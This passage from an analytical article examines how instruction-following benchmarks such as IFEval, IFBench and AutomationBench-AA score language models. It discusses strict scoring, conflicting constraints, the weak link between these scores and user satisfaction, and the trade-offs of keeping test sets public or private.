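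The overall scores understate how well models would do on prompts like the ones in the survey. The test has equal numbers of prompts at each depth, but about 67% of the surveyed templates had no nesting, 21% had one level, 11% had two and 2% had three or more. If the scores were weighted by those percentages, GPT-5.5 would score about 73% instead of 53.7%. This is a rough estimate, because Mao and Chen generated the test prompts automatically, and the prompts are worded more uniformly than real requests. In addition, the survey covers templates that developers wrote for software, and people typing into a chatbot may ask for different things.

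### Long tasks and satisfied users

The Intelligence Index still tests instruction following after dropping IFBench, because several of its current tests penalize models for breaking conditions within longer jobs. In AutomationBench-AA, a model works across simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A program checks which goals the model achieved and whether it broke any guardrail, meaning something that had to stay as it was. Breaking any guardrail reduces the score for the task to zero. If the manager asked an agent to email the water notice to all 40 tenants and leave former tenants alone, an agent that emailed all 40 and one former tenant would score zero.

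Two other tests in the Index are similarly strict. In GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, a response gets credit only if it meets every criterion. In FrontierCode 2.0, a change to a software project scores zero if it fails any essential check. This scoring resembles prompt-level accuracy, but a model can also fail because it misread a document or wrote faulty code, so the scores don't show how many failures came from ignoring an instruction.

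Some indirect evidence suggests that IFBench scores poorly predict how models do on longer work. The leading Claude models in Ai2's May figures scored at least 17 points below GPT-5.5 on IFBench. In June, a newer Claude model, Opus 4.8, scored 1638 to GPT-5.5's 1531 on GDPval-AA v2, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Opus would win about 65% of direct comparisons. But Opus 4.8 may follow instructions better than the earlier Claude models did, and language models judge those comparisons. A better study would check whether, among many models, those with higher IFBench scores break fewer explicit instructions during long tasks.

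The link between instruction-following scores and user satisfaction is also uncertain. ComplexBench's scores matched people's preferences only about 60% of the time, and Pyatkin and colleagues' training on constraints raised a model's IFEval score but lowered its AlpacaEval score. Neither IFEval nor IFBench includes users' ratings of whether responses were useful. Researchers could collect those ratings and compare them with the constraint scores for the same responses.

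### What neither kind of test covers

Math tests and IFEval-style tests don't show how a model handles conflicting instructions, because their designers try to remove such conflicts. Mao and Chen use a table of incompatible constraints so that no part of a response has to be both all capitals and all lowercase. Their program also checks whether the length limits leave enough room for the required words. For example, a headline that must include "report" and "policy" needs at least 13 characters, counting the space between them.

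Real users make conflicting requests. The manager might ask for a notice under 70 words that lists the street addresses of 30 buildings. A sensible response would point out the problem and perhaps suggest putting the addresses on a second page. IFEval accidentally includes a few impossible prompts, and strict scoring fails both models that explain the conflict and models that ignore it. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects in the Index, lets a model give up with an explanation if the request is incoherent, but the model can't ask the user what they meant, which is often the best response.

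Both kinds of test also don't measure whether a response gives users what they want but don't say. A manager who needs to store 192 liters would probably like to know that ten 20-liter containers are enough. Neither a math test nor an instruction test gives credit for adding this, and the instruction test may penalize the extra words. A rubric can reward it, but only if its author thinks of it.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor IFEval++ assesses how well a response does the underlying task. Two water notices can meet every constraint even if one is clear and the other confusing. AA-Briefcase is meant to capture such differences. It checks each piece of work against a list, and model judges also compare two pieces for depth of analysis and presentation. This makes the scores depend on judges again, which IFEval was designed to avoid.

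### The case for narrow checks

Supporters of program-checked tests can reply that the tests' narrowness makes the results reproducible. Ai2 points out that it released IFBench openly, so anyone can see what the test measures, and Artificial Analysis could run it on a wide range of models. A program that counts commas will give the same result next year, whereas a new version of a model used as a judge can change the scores even if the responses stay the same. In August 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that graded three of the tests in its Index.

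Exact checks also cover much of what developers ask for. Mao and Chen cite an earlier study of developers' prompts in which over 80% of the output constraints were objectively verifiable ones, such as required fields, formats and lengths. In software, breaking one of these can make an otherwise excellent response useless, because the next program can't read it. Dong and colleagues defend leaving out content with a related argument, that a response hasn't fully followed the prompt if it breaks a constraint, however good the rest is.

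The 80% figure gives every constraint equal weight, regardless of importance. The manager's request has four verifiable constraints and one semantic instruction, so it is also 80% verifiable, but having exactly three bullet points would do little for residents who can't understand the notice. Developers may also write verifiable constraints because their software needs them, so the share of such constraints could be lower in ordinary conversation.

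Making a test public also has a drawback, because developers can train on its constraints. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Index in September, it gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. Dong and colleagues could inspect IFEval's questions for faults because they are public, but outsiders can't inspect private ones. Test makers could compromise by publishing the checking programs and the types of constraint but keeping the prompts private. Outsiders could then check the scoring, but developers could still train on the same types of constraint.
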